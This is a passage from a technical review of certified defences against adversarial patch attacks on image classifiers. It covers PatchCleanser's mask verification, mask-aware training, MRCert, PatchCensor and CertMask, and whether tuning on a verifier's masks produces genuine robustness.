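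The random squares in this comparison were 128 pixels wide, while the verification masks were only 100 or 69, so the squares' larger size may have made up for their random positions. A cleaner experiment would run the greedy search on masks that the verifier never uses, such as squares of the same size as its masks but at random positions, and then certify with the usual set. If certified accuracy were as high as with ordinary Greedy Cutout, training on the verifier's exact masks would not matter. Saha and colleagues did not try this. Their tests with four or five masks per side only partly answer the question, because those masks, 85 and 76 pixels wide, are also blank squares on a regular grid.

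With 36 masks on ImageNet, the ViT's advantage from Greedy Cutout over random squares shrank with patch size, from 4.2 points against a 3% patch to 1.9 against a 2% patch and 0.4 against a 1% patch. Smaller patches call for smaller verification masks, but Saha and colleagues give tuning mask sizes only for a 3% patch, so it is unclear whether they tuned again for each patch size. If they did not, the shrinking advantage could be a sign of overfitting to mask size. But the ResNet's advantage fell only from 5.7 points to 4.7, so such overfitting would have to affect some networks much more than others.

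### Mask-aware training on traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues used the verifier's masks more directly, without any search. To reduce the 50% to 59% error rates under central masks, they trained a network to minimise

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∼π ℓ(f(x⊙mᵢ⊙mⱼ), y).

This is the average loss ℓ over all training pictures x with labels y, and over pairs of verification masks mᵢ and mⱼ drawn from a distribution π. The algorithm draws the first mask from the 16 in the inner four-by-four part of the grid half the time, and from all 36 otherwise. It draws the second evenly from all 36. Every training picture gets a pair of masks, and the network never sees a whole sign during training.

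This makes the first mask an inner one 72% of the time, compared with 44% if every mask were equally likely. It has a smaller effect on the four masks over the very centre, since the bias applies to all 16 inner masks. At least one of those four appears in about 27% of the training pictures, compared with 21% without the bias.

The method needs only one run of the network per training picture, so it takes much less computation than Greedy Cutout. But over 40 epochs, the small network is trained on each picture under at most 40 of the 666 mask combinations that the verifier checks. To pass the check on new pictures, it has to generalise from those combinations to the rest.

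Saxena and colleagues trained the small network from scratch on masked signs. They started ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights and trained it on masked signs for 30 epochs. Strictly speaking, this is not post-tuning, because neither network had first learned to classify ordinary signs. The researchers compared each network with one of the same architecture trained the same way but without masks.

Both networks gained more than fifty points of certified accuracy, reaching 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. With 2,000 test pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, which is much smaller than the gains. The small network's peak of errors under central masks also disappeared. Saxena and colleagues describe the centre bias as a way to make the network rely on cues towards the edge of the sign. These cues could be the visible parts of a digit or accidental features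 that go with certain signs in this collection, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

It is also hard to tell which part of the training produced the gain. Saxena and colleagues did not train a network without the centre bias, with random squares, or with Greedy Cutout, and they certified only with the 36 masks used in training. SVHN is a rough comparison, since its pictures also have the decisive symbol in the middle. PatchCleanser's random squares raised a ResNet on SVHN from 0.9% to 65.3% without using the verifier's masks. Random squares might therefore have produced much of the gain on traffic signs too.

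### Evidence from outside mask certification

No study appears to have set out to measure overfitting to verification masks. *PatchDEMUX* limits tuning to five epochs because, according to a footnote, longer tuning led to overfitting. The paper selects the best version of each network by its loss on held-out data, so the footnote probably refers to ordinary overfitting to the training pictures.

Research on recognising partly covered faces deals with a similar problem more openly, though without certificates. *Enhancing Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Recognition with Occlusion Maps* (2017) argues that a network trained only with black patches would do well on faces covered by black patches but not by patches of another brightness. The paper therefore varies the brightness of the patches and adds several kinds of noise. PatchCleanser's verifier always uses the same kind of blank square,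 so this weakness would not lower a network's certified accuracy, and the check would never reveal it.

*End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. The authors divided nine kinds of face covering, such as cups, scarves and sunglasses, into three groups. They trained a network with one group and tested it on the other two, and accuracy hardly fell. For two of the three training groups, accuracy was higher on the unseen kinds than on all nine together, which they attribute to differences in size. Their network learns where the face is covered and discards the features from that area, so the appearance of the covering matters less. PatchCleanser's base networks lack this component, so the result may not apply to them.

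A network can also learn to tolerate missing parts before anyone chooses a mask set. *ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, used vision transformers that had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. A transformer can leave out the covered pieces, so it doesn't have to adapt to a blank square or an artificial edge. Without tuning the networks for the check, *ViP* improved certified detection of patches on ImageNet by up to about 16% over the best earlier method. Its check is easier to pass than PatchCleanser's, because the labels only have to agree under one mask at a time, and the defence raises an alarm if they don't.

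## Does passing the mask check mean that the network is robust?

Passing the mask check on an image proves that the defended classifier labels that image correctly, whatever an attacker puts into a single patch of the stated size. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so tuning can't make a certificate false. But the certificate covers only the defended classifier, and the network inside it may not be robust on its own.

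This is possible because neither the verifier nor the defence ever runs the network on a whole picture. A network could correctly label every picture that has a blank square on it and label every other picture a cat. Its certified accuracy would be 100%, and the defended classifier would resist every allowed patch. Without the masking procedure, the network would mislabel almost every picture, even if nobody attacked it.

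Nobody has reported a network this lopsided. The two networks that Saxena and colleagues trained only on masked traffic signs still labelled 97.3% and 97.9% of whole signs correctly without the defence. But certified accuracy sets no lower limit on how well the network alone resists patches, so that resistance has to be measured in experiments.

### The network without the defence

Saxena and colleagues attacked their networks with actual patches. For each of 2,000 test signs, they chose a random position and took 100 optimisation steps to find a patch that raised the loss of the undefended network. They then gave the patched sign to the network alone and to the defended classifier. The table shows the share of patched signs that each labelled correctly, with certified accuracy for comparison.

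| Network | Training | Network alone | With the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 76.1% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network | Mask-aware | 70.0% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.6% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 80.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

With 2,000 signs, luck in the choice of signs could explain a difference of up to about three points. The small network's loss of 6.1 points on its own and ResNet-50's gain of 4.1 are therefore probably real for these networks. But each result comes from a single training run, and another random start might give a different result. The two networks also differ in size, picture resolution and earlier training, so the results don't show why one lost and the other gained.

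The defence made the ordinary networks slightly worse, because they mislabel many masked signs. After mask-aware training it helped, adding 10.9 points for the small network and 5.0 for ResNet-50. The training therefore made the defence more useful against these patches, but by much less than one might expect from the rise of more than fifty points in certified accuracy.

Accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on the defended classifier's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. For ResNet-50, robust accuracy lies between 4.8% and 74.6% after ordinary training, and between 60.0% and 85.7% after mask-aware training. These ranges overlap, so the measurements don't prove that mask-aware training made the defended classifier more robust, though it very likely did. The attack targeted the undefended network and placed the patch at one random position per sign. An attacker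 who knew about the defence could target the centre of the sign, where masks cause the most errors in the ordinarily trained network, and would probably lower the 74.6% considerably.

The figures for the networks alone are probably too high as well. Zhou and colleagues ran a more thorough attack while testing MRCert, with 80 random starts per picture and 150 steps from each, and kept the most damaging patch. They attacked a vision transformer that they had tuned on pictures with one or two masks, applied to intermediate features as in PatchCURE. The table shows how the network alone did on 500 attacked pictures from each dataset, and its certified accuracy inside PatchCURE on the full test sets. All pictures were 224 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the area.

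| Pictures | Network alone, 16-pixel patch | Network alone, 32-pixel patch | Certified accuracy, 16-pixel patch | Certified accuracy, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14.6% | 0.0% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| ImageNette | 54.6% | 0.0% | 97.2% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 0.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |

A network can therefore pass the mask check on more than 90% of pictures and still fail on every attacked picture when the masks are removed. Zhou and colleagues did not attack an untuned version of the network, so tuning may have helped a little against weaker attacks, but hardly any benefit remained against the 32-pixel patches.

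### Could the masks give away the label?

A network might also pass the check for a bad reason, by reading the label from the position of the masks. A similar problem occurs in adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method attacks a picture in one step by shifting each pixel slightly to raise the loss for the true label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) trained and tested networks on such pictures. Accuracy became much higher on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack only makes pictures harder to classify. The paper calls this label leaking. The true label determines the shifts, so a network can learn to infer the label from them. The paper recommends testing with methods that do not use the true label directly.

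The leak may not fully explain the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect even when the attack had no access to true labels, and argued that the effect is a natural result of adversarial training. After a network is trained on one-step attacks, a step in the attack's direction can lower the loss.

In Greedy Cutout, the method of Saha and colleagues, the label influences where the masks go, which is what caused the original suspicion. The method selects the masks with the highest loss for the true label. If masks on pictures of churches usually covered the steeple at the top, a network could learn to predict "church" whenever the top was blank. Nine masks give 45 combinations, in principle more than enough to encode the ten labels of CIFAR-10.

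But this trick would not work in certification. The verifier applies all the masks, singly and in pairs, to every picture, whatever its label, and uses the true label only afterwards to check the network's predictions. The position of a mask therefore carries no information about the label. A network that relied on it would change its prediction as the mask moved, and one wrong prediction is enough to lose the certificate. If leakage in training had any effect, it would lower certified accuracy.

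This is an inference from how the two procedures work, and nobody seems to have tested it. It fits the results of Saha and colleagues, since a serious leak would have made it hard for Greedy Cutout to beat random squares in all 56 comparisons in their main results. There is no reason to suspect a leak with random squares or with mask-aware training on traffic signs, because both draw the masks without using the label. A leak would matter if somebody measured accuracy only under the worst masks for each true label, because the test would then contain the same clue as the training.

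### Larger patches, more patches and new pictures

A certificate also no longer holds if the patch is even slightly too large. Saxena and colleagues use 9-pixel masks, placed every 5 pixels, to cover a 5-pixel patch. The first mask along one side covers pixels 0 to 8 and the second covers pixels 5 to 13. A 6-pixel patch that starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 9, so neither mask covers it completely. Some mask still hides the whole patch at 23 of the 27 starting points along each side, or 73% of positions in two dimensions, but the attacker can choose one of the remaining positions.

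The defended classifier may well resist many larger patches, but the certificate gives no information about them. To get a guarantee, the engineer has to build larger masks and run the verifier again.

Two patches are much harder to defend against than one, because the network must give the right label under every combination of up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues measured how often their tuned transformer does this. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 63.5% against one 16-pixel patch to 38.7% against two, and from 53.4% to 15.6% with 32-pixel patches. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, it fell from 80.9% to 28.2%. PatchCURE certified no pictures against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

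For new pictures without a label, Xiang and colleagues offer certified accuracy only as an estimate. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, say that the new picture must be clean and come from the same source as the test pictures. If the verifier certifies 60% of a large random sample of German traffic signs, there is about a 60% chance that it could certify another clean sign drawn in the same way. The estimate may be wrong for signs from another country or camera. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of certified robustness, argue that the usual benchmarks are too uniform for their results to transfer reliably to other data.

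### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

A classifier in a car receives pictures that may already contain a patch, and it has no clean originals to compare them with. A certificate for a clean test picture doesn't help. It shows that patched copies of that picture would get the right label, but the car can't tell whether a picture from its camera is a patched copy of one that would have passed the mask check.

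The obvious remedy is to run the verifier on the incoming picture, with the classifier's answer in place of the true label, but Cullen and colleagues warn that this can mislead. A certificate shows only that no allowed change would alter the answer, which can also be true of an attacked picture that the classifier gets wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label qualifies for a certificate on every picture. They write mainly about faint changes to the whole picture, but the same reasoning applies to patches. They also worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions, and they point out that an attacker who can see the certificates can avoid searching where no attack would work.

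Yatsura and colleagues found a use for such a certificate. If an attacker turned a clean picture x into x′ with one patch, then x also differs from x′ by one patch. A proof that no single patch can change the defended classifier's label for x′ therefore covers x as well, so x′ gets the same label as x, even though nobody has seen x.

This works for defences that vote, by a rule described in *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The defence divides the picture into many overlapping pieces, classifies each piece separately and returns the label with the most votes. If a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, then at worst it moves Δ votes from the leading label to the runner-up and shrinks the lead by 2Δ, so a lead of more than 2Δ is safe. The defender can check the lead on any picture, patched or not, by counting the votes. To guarantee in advance that every patched copy will still have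 a lead of more than 2Δ, the clean picture needs a lead of more than 4Δ.

Such a margin is hard to reach. Yatsura and colleagues tried a toy example in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, with a patch covering only 0.1% of the image. They could give this stronger guarantee for 42.0% of pixels on one dataset of everyday scenes and 28.2% on another.

PatchCleanser's check can't be reused in this way. If x passes the check, the network gives x the same label with and without the mask c that covers the patch. Under c, x′ is the same as x, so the network gives x′ that label too. But if the patch works, the network gives the unmasked x′ a different label, so x′ fails the check. The defended classifier still returns the right label for x′, but it can't issue a certificate for it, and this happens precisely when an attack on the network has succeeded.

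Adding masks to guard against two patches does not solve the problem, as Zhou and colleagues explain in their paper on MRCert. It strengthens the guarantee for the clean picture x, but x′ still fails the new check for the same reason. MRCert instead treats clean and patched pictures differently. It chooses a label in up to four steps:

1. If the network gives the same label to the whole picture and to every copy with one or two masks, MRCert returns that label.
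2. Otherwise, it searches for one mask to which it can add any two further masks without changing the label, and returns the label under that mask.
3. If there is no such mask, it searches for a pair of masks with the same property.
4. If this fails too, it returns the network's label for the whole picture.

A label from the first step gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from the second step gets one if there is at least one mask that MRCert can combine with any three more masks without changing the label. Labels from the last two steps never get a certificate.

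PatchCleanser adds one further mask at a time, while MRCert adds two. MRCert needs the extra mask because a certificate for a picture that already contains a patch has to allow for another one. With two patches, one further mask could leave the second patch in view, and an attacker could use that patch to fake agreement.

Suppose the network labels a clean picture correctly without masks and under every combination of up to four. An attacker adds a patch, and mask c covers it. With c in place, the patched picture is identical to the masked clean one, so c and any three further masks produce the right label. This is the condition for a certificate in the second step, so every patched copy of the clean picture gets both the right label and a certificate. Following Yatsura and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues call the share of clean pictures for which this holds round-trip certified accuracy.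 The four-mask condition is also PatchCURE's condition for two patches, so the figures are the same.

In tests on 500 attacked pictures per dataset, PatchCURE certified none of the pictures on which the patch had fooled the network, as the theory predicts. MRCert certified between 24.8% and 88.1% of those pictures with the right label. The table covers all attacked pictures, including those on which the patch failed. Its last column gives round-trip certified accuracy on the full clean test sets.

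| Pictures and patch width | Right label, PatchCURE | Right label, MRCert | Right label and certificate, MRCert | Round-trip certified, MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 67.6% | 62.4% | 44.2% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 62.2% | 49.0% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| ImageNette, 16 pixels | 98.4% | 97.4% | 93.8% | 87.4% |
| ImageNette, 32 pixels | 98.0% | 95.2% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 94.4% | 93.0% | 77.4% | 63.3% |
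| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 91.0% | 82.4% | 46.8% | 28.2% |

MRCert issued certificates more often than the last column guarantees, because a round-trip certificate has to hold for every possible patch and each attacked picture carried only one. The trade-off is lower accuracy under attack. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, MRCert labeled 49.0% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE. A defender who needs to know which labels to trust has a reason to accept that lower accuracy, but PatchCURE is the better choice if only accuracy matters.

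MRCert usually did better than voting, the main alternative. On ImageNet, the voting defence from *CrossCert* reached a round-trip figure of 30.5% for 16-pixel patches and 12.1% for 32-pixel patches. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, it reached 28.6%, slightly higher than MRCert.

The number of checks grows quickly with the number of masks used together. A set of 36 masks gives 666 combinations of one or two, but 66,711 of up to four. Zhou and colleagues save time by masking intermediate features, and they certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 34 hours on a single graphics card, or about two and a half seconds per image. They trained their network with only one or two masks at a time. Tuning it on three or four at a time, or on difficult combinations as in Greedy Cutout, might raise the figures.

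MRCert's guarantee assumes that each incoming picture is either clean or has one patch of at most the stated size. Even then, the certificate proves only that the answer matches the one for the clean original, which may be wrong. Suppose a mask hides the digits on a 30 sign and the network always predicts 50, whatever other masks are added. MRCert could then return and certify 50 for both the clean sign and a patched copy. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem for voting defences, which make more mistakes on clean pictures, but it applies to their own method too. Their results count only certificates with the right label, so they don't show how often MRCert certifies a wrong one.

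## Which masks can be filtered out without losing the guarantee?

A picture loses its certificate if the network gets even one masked copy wrong, and a few masks can cause most of the mistakes. The engineer can safely drop any masked picture during tuning, but can drop a mask during verification only if the remaining masks still cover every position where the attacker could put the patch.

### Dropping masks from the check

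A patch of 2 by 2 pixels can sit in 36 positions on a 7 by 7 image, because it has six possible starting points along each side. With three masks per side, each mask is 3 pixels wide, and the masks start at pixels 0, 2 and 4. Each of the nine masks fully covers four of these positions, and no two masks fully cover the same one.

Suppose the network often fails under the central mask, and the engineer removes it. All four patch positions that this mask covered include the exact centre pixel, which none of the other eight masks touches. If an attacker puts the patch in one of those positions, part of it will be visible in every run of the network, even with two masks at once. More pictures will now pass the check, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the proof relied on having one copy that was certain to be free of the patch.

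The same would happen with the traffic signs that Saxena and colleagues tested, where the small network made most of its errors under the four central masks. Those are the only masks that cover the patch in 100 of its 784 possible positions. Without them, certified accuracy would probably rise a lot, but the signs would have no guaranteed protection against a patch over the digits.

An engineer can safely remove a mask if other masks cover all its patch positions, or replace a troublesome mask with smaller ones. In the 7-by-7 picture, four masks of 2 by 2 pixels, one for each patch position, can replace the central mask. This raises the number of checks from 45 to 78, but each new mask hides only 4 pixels instead of 9. The engineer can also narrow the threat model, for instance if an attacker can't physically reach part of the scene. The certificate remains true but covers fewer attacks.

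Choosing the masks separately for each picture is riskier. Suppose the defence ignores the masked copy on which the network is least confident. The attacker can't change the copy in which a mask hides the patch, but can make the network more confident on the others, so that the defence ignores the copy it needs. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) describes a milder version of this problem in the Minority Reports defence, which discards the lowest score to tolerate outliers. This improves its overall performance but causes it to miss some attacks.

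### Dropping pictures from tuning

The verifier runs after tuning, with the full mask set, so a bad filter can lower certified accuracy but can't make a certificate false. The obvious pictures to drop are those in which the masks hide the whole object. If two masks cover a hamster in a cage, only bars and sawdust remain visible. The label is still "hamster", so the network can lower its loss only by associating that label with the bars, the sawdust or the masks. It may then learn to call an empty cage a hamster. Greedy Cutout probably produces such pictures more often than random squares do, because it searches for the masks with the highest loss.

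Verification also favors networks that guess the label from the surroundings, because a picture passes only if the network gives the right label under every pair of masks, including pairs that hide a small object. Filtering out pictures with the object hidden during tuning might therefore lower certified accuracy, even if it made the network more sensible.

Huang and colleagues tested how object size affects certification in a defence that detects patches. They shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 20 pixels wide and padded them back to full size, which made the object smaller without adding useful surroundings. After they retrained the network, certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%. On ImageNet, they could still certify 51.0% of the fifth of pictures with the smallest objects, and the accuracy of the certified answers did not clearly depend on object size. They suspect that the networks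 use other features, such as texture, which they say may be a kind of overfitting.

### A filter based on the network's own answers

The nearest tested filter comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They built it for randomized smoothing, a defence against faint changes to the whole picture that does not use masks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network labels a noisy copy correctly with probability p, then no change smaller than

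R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 1 and p = 97.7%, the radius R is about 2.

In Jang and colleagues' version, a second network called a denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. When the noise is strong, the denoiser sometimes produces a different object, which they call a hallucination. Training on that copy with the original label teaches the classifier a false association, as does training on the cage without its hamster.

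Their filter keeps a denoised copy only if the classifier currently gives it the right label. They make M copies of each picture and apply the filter again at every training step, since the classifier keeps changing. If no copy passes, they keep the one with the highest score for the true label, because otherwise training starts slowly. The network then minimises

(1/M) Σ ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λA,

where the sum runs over the copies x̂ that passed, ℓ is the usual loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. This term, A, is an adversarial loss. The algorithm searches near the denoised copies for a small change that moves the network's output as far as possible from its average over all M copies, and trains the network to resist it. It does this only if all M copies passed the filter.

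On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues' method reached 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 2, compared with 29.5% for the best earlier denoising method. Training updated only about 1% as many weights as the classifier contains. But the two methods used different classifiers, so the filter may not account for the whole gain. Jang and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and σ = 1. The table shows certified accuracy at four radii, where radius 0 means no attack.

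| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| No filter on the usual loss | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| No filter on the adversarial loss | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Usual loss on all copies, no adversarial loss | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |

Filtering the usual loss lowered accuracy by 4.3 points without an attack but raised it by 1.8 points at radius 1.5. Without the filter on the adversarial loss, the network did hardly better than random guessing among ten classes. Searching for hard examples can evidently do great harm when some of them no longer contain the object. Greedy Cutout also searches for hard examples and has no filter, yet it beats random squares, so hidden objects seem to be a smaller problem there.

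The filter may not transfer well to masks. When the network mislabels a masked picture, the mask may have hidden the object, or the network may have missed an object that is still visible. Saha and colleagues designed Greedy Cutout to fix the second kind of error, but this filter would discard those pictures along with the ones where the object is hidden. Reapplying the filter at every step would help a little, since a picture can return once the network labels it correctly. It might be better to drop a picture only if the masks cover nearly all of the object's bounding box. There appear to be no published tests of either filter on masked pictures.

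### Removing the covered pieces

Blanking out parts of an image can mislead a network even when the object is still visible. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet pictures and gave them to a ResNet-50. When half the picture was blacked out, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

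For comparison, they removed the same squares from a vision transformer's input without painting over them. The transformer turns each small square piece of the picture into a token, a list of numbers that also records the piece's position. It can process any collection of tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels. The transformer's answers stayed spread over the classes, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually related to the original.

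Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks on images with half the pieces missing. This made the ResNet much more stable but hardly changed the transformer. Some of the benefit of mask tuning may therefore come from teaching a network to ignore blank squares, which is useful inside the defence but only corrects a problem the masks caused. This effect would also help explain why training with random squares improved PatchCleanser's ResNet on ImageNet by 11.4 points and its ViT by only 2.7.

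Transformers can still show the bias if the defence paints over the pixels, as PatchCleanser does. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They reduced the bias without retraining the network, by applying a correction Wz + b to its output scores z. They chose the matrix W and the vector b to make the answer for a masked picture match the network's answer for the whole one. Since such a simple correction works, they argue that the bias is often superficial. A similar correction might raise certified accuracy, but they did not test it on a certified defence.

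Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used token removal in a voting defence in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. The defence shows the network one 19-pixel-wide column of the picture at a time and takes a vote over all 224 columns. Against a patch covering 2% of the picture, they certified 38.3% of ImageNet pictures with a transformer and 28.1% with a larger convolutional network.

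Token removal doesn't explain this advantage. Salman and colleagues had already trained the transformer on masked pictures, and its accuracy on them barely changed when they kept the black tokens. The main benefit of removing tokens was speed. They also removed only tokens that were completely black. With 16-pixel pieces, a common size, a 19-pixel column always leaves some pieces partly black, so the network still receives the edges of the mask.

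Their convolutional networks did overfit to the masked copies. Test accuracy fell when training ran too long, and stopping earlier raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 by nearly 10%. This was probably ordinary overfitting to the training pictures, since the test used the same kind of mask. Their results with different column widths come closer to testing overfitting to masks. A ResNet-50 trained on 19-pixel columns certified 19.0% of pictures with 37-pixel columns, while one trained on 37-pixel columns certified 27%. A small transformer gained at most 1.3 points over its result with 19-pixel columns. The ResNet therefore depended much more on the training width, although wider columns also show more of the picture and may be better to learn from.

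### PatchCensor

To remove the edges as well, the masks have to line up with the tokens. Huang and colleagues do this in PatchCensor by preventing the rest of the network from using any token in a chosen block. If the patch is p pixels wide and each token covers a square q pixels wide, the patch can touch at most ⌈p/q⌉ + 1 tokens along each side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the block must be at least that many tokens on each side.

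For example, a 30-by-30 picture with 10-pixel pieces has three pieces per side. A 5-pixel patch can touch two pieces in each direction, so the defence removes blocks of two by two pieces. Such a block fits in four places, and in at least one of them it hides the whole patch. For a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel pieces and a 32-pixel patch, the blocks are three by three pieces and fit in 144 places.

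PatchCensor certifies an answer if the network gives the same label to the whole picture and to every copy with a block removed. Suppose a clean picture passes this test with the right label, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the removed blocks covers the patch, so that copy still gets the right label. If all the labels agree, they must all be right. If they disagree, PatchCensor raises an alarm but can't determine which label is correct.

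Huang and colleagues compared it with a version of Minority Reports that blacks out pixels for a ResNet-50. They tested both methods before and after fine-tuning the networks on pictures with missing regions. The table shows the change in certified accuracy from fine-tuning, averaged over seven patch sizes from 0.5% to 25% of the picture.

| Pictures | Transformer, tokens removed | ResNet-50, pixels blacked out |
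|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +5.4 points | +33.4 points |
| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | −0.7 | +8.3 |
| ImageNet | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| German traffic signs | +26.9 | +19.0 |

On CIFAR-10 and Food-101, fine-tuning helped much more when masked regions were black pixels than when their tokens were removed. We would expect this if much of fine-tuning consists of learning to ignore black pixels, but the ImageNet results do not fit this explanation, and the comparison also changes the type of network. On traffic signs, both networks improved a lot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the sign filling most of the picture, so that a missing region usually hides part of it. Removing tokens gets rid of the blank square, but the network still has to recognise the sign from what remains. It could also still detect where the missing region is, because the other tokens record their positions.

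### CertMask and the vote

PatchCensor needs only one round of masks because it doesn't have to recover the label. CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, is meant to recover the label in one round by covering every patch position several times. If k masks cover each position, k of the masked copies are free of the patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

Let the picture be n pixels wide, the patch p and each mask w. A mask covers the patch if the patch's centre falls within a central region of the mask that is w − p pixels wide. To cover every position k = a·b times, Lyu and colleagues place the masks a times as densely in one direction and b times as densely in the other. The number of masks is

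N = ⌈an/(w − p)⌉ × ⌈bn/(w − p)⌉.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, CertMask uses n = 224, p = 32, w = 48, a = 3 and b = 2, which gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but with these settings it needs more runs than the 666 checks PatchCleanser's verifier makes with 36 masks.

Lyu and colleagues report large gains. With a ResNet on ImageNet, they give a certified accuracy of 69.8% against a 2% patch, compared with 53.0% for PatchCleanser. With a ViT on CIFAR-10, they report 96.4%, compared with 89.1%. They also compare their 75.5% for a ViT on ImageNet with 64.9% for Greedy Cutout. They report about 66.8% on ImageNet against a patch 130 pixels wide, which is hard to explain because certified accuracy fell to 62% when they made the masks 120 pixels wide, and a 130-pixel patch would need even larger masks.

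Their theorems concern coverage. The main one proves that covering every position k times takes at least k⌈n²/(w − p)²⌉ masks, for a square picture and square masks. It assumes that all the masks are identical and that there is one rectangular patch of known size, no larger than a mask. It doesn't prove that the defence returns the right label, which depends on how CertMask counts the labels:

- If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label.
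- If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that one.
- Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

The second rule can fail because the attacker doesn't have to fool the network on every copy in which part of the patch is visible. If the attacker did, the true label would appear exactly k times and the rule would work. Suppose there are nine masks, k is 1, and the picture shows a dog. One mask hides the patch, so that copy gets the label "dog". The attacker can influence the other eight copies.

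| Labels on the other eight copies | Total votes | CertMask's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight "cat" | dog 1, cat 8 | Dog |
| Seven "cat", one "dog" | dog 2, cat 7 | Cat |
| Seven "cat", one "fox" | dog 1, fox 1, cat 7 | Unclear, since two labels appear exactly once |

The attack in the second row is weaker than the one in the first, but it succeeds. A larger k doesn't solve the problem. With 1,176 masks and k = 6, an attacker who fools the network on 1,169 copies and leaves one alone produces seven votes for "dog" and 1,169 for "cat", so CertMask returns "cat". To guarantee the right label, the proof would have to assume that every copy with a visible piece of patch gets a wrong label, and that no wrong label appears exactly k times. The theorem also guarantees only that at least k masks cover the patch, while the counting rule needs exactly k.

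An ordinary majority vote can't provide the guarantee for CertMask either. In Salman and colleagues' defence, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 50 of the 224 columns, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. In CertMask, the patch can affect 1,170 of the 1,176 copies, so no lead is large enough to be safe.

Repeating the same masks adds nothing, because the network gives identical copies identical labels. With a ViT on ImageNet and a 3% patch, Lyu and colleagues found that six identical sets of masks gave a natural accuracy of 82.0% and a certified accuracy of 78.6%, the same as a single set. If six different masks cover each patch position, an engineer could remove any five masks and every position would still lie under at least one. But removing even one would make CertMask's count wrong for the positions that mask covered.

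CertMask's first rule is sound for the same reason as PatchCensor's. If the network labels a clean picture correctly under every mask, unanimous labels on a patched copy must be right. This guarantees that the defence can detect an attack but not that it can recover the label, so CertMask's figures aren't directly comparable with PatchCleanser's. Adding PatchCleanser's second round would guarantee recovery too. Covering each position once with the same 48-pixel masks takes 196 masks, so the verifier would then have to check 19,306 combinations for every picture.

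## Do networks trained with interval bounds overfit to their verifier?

PatchCleanser checks a fixed list of pictures, but an attacker who may change every pixel slightly can produce far too many pictures to check. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead calculates limits on the scores the network could give any of them. Engineers can train a network to keep these limits narrow, which raises the same doubt as tuning on verification masks, that the network may overfit to its verifier.

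Unlike PatchCleanser's certificates, an IBP certificate applies to the base network itself, because there is no masking procedure around it.

### How the bound becomes a training loss

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each of them by at most ε. IBP begins with an interval for each pixel and works out an interval for each neuron, one layer at a time. It describes an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the new intervals have

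centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Most networks then apply a ReLU to each neuron, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

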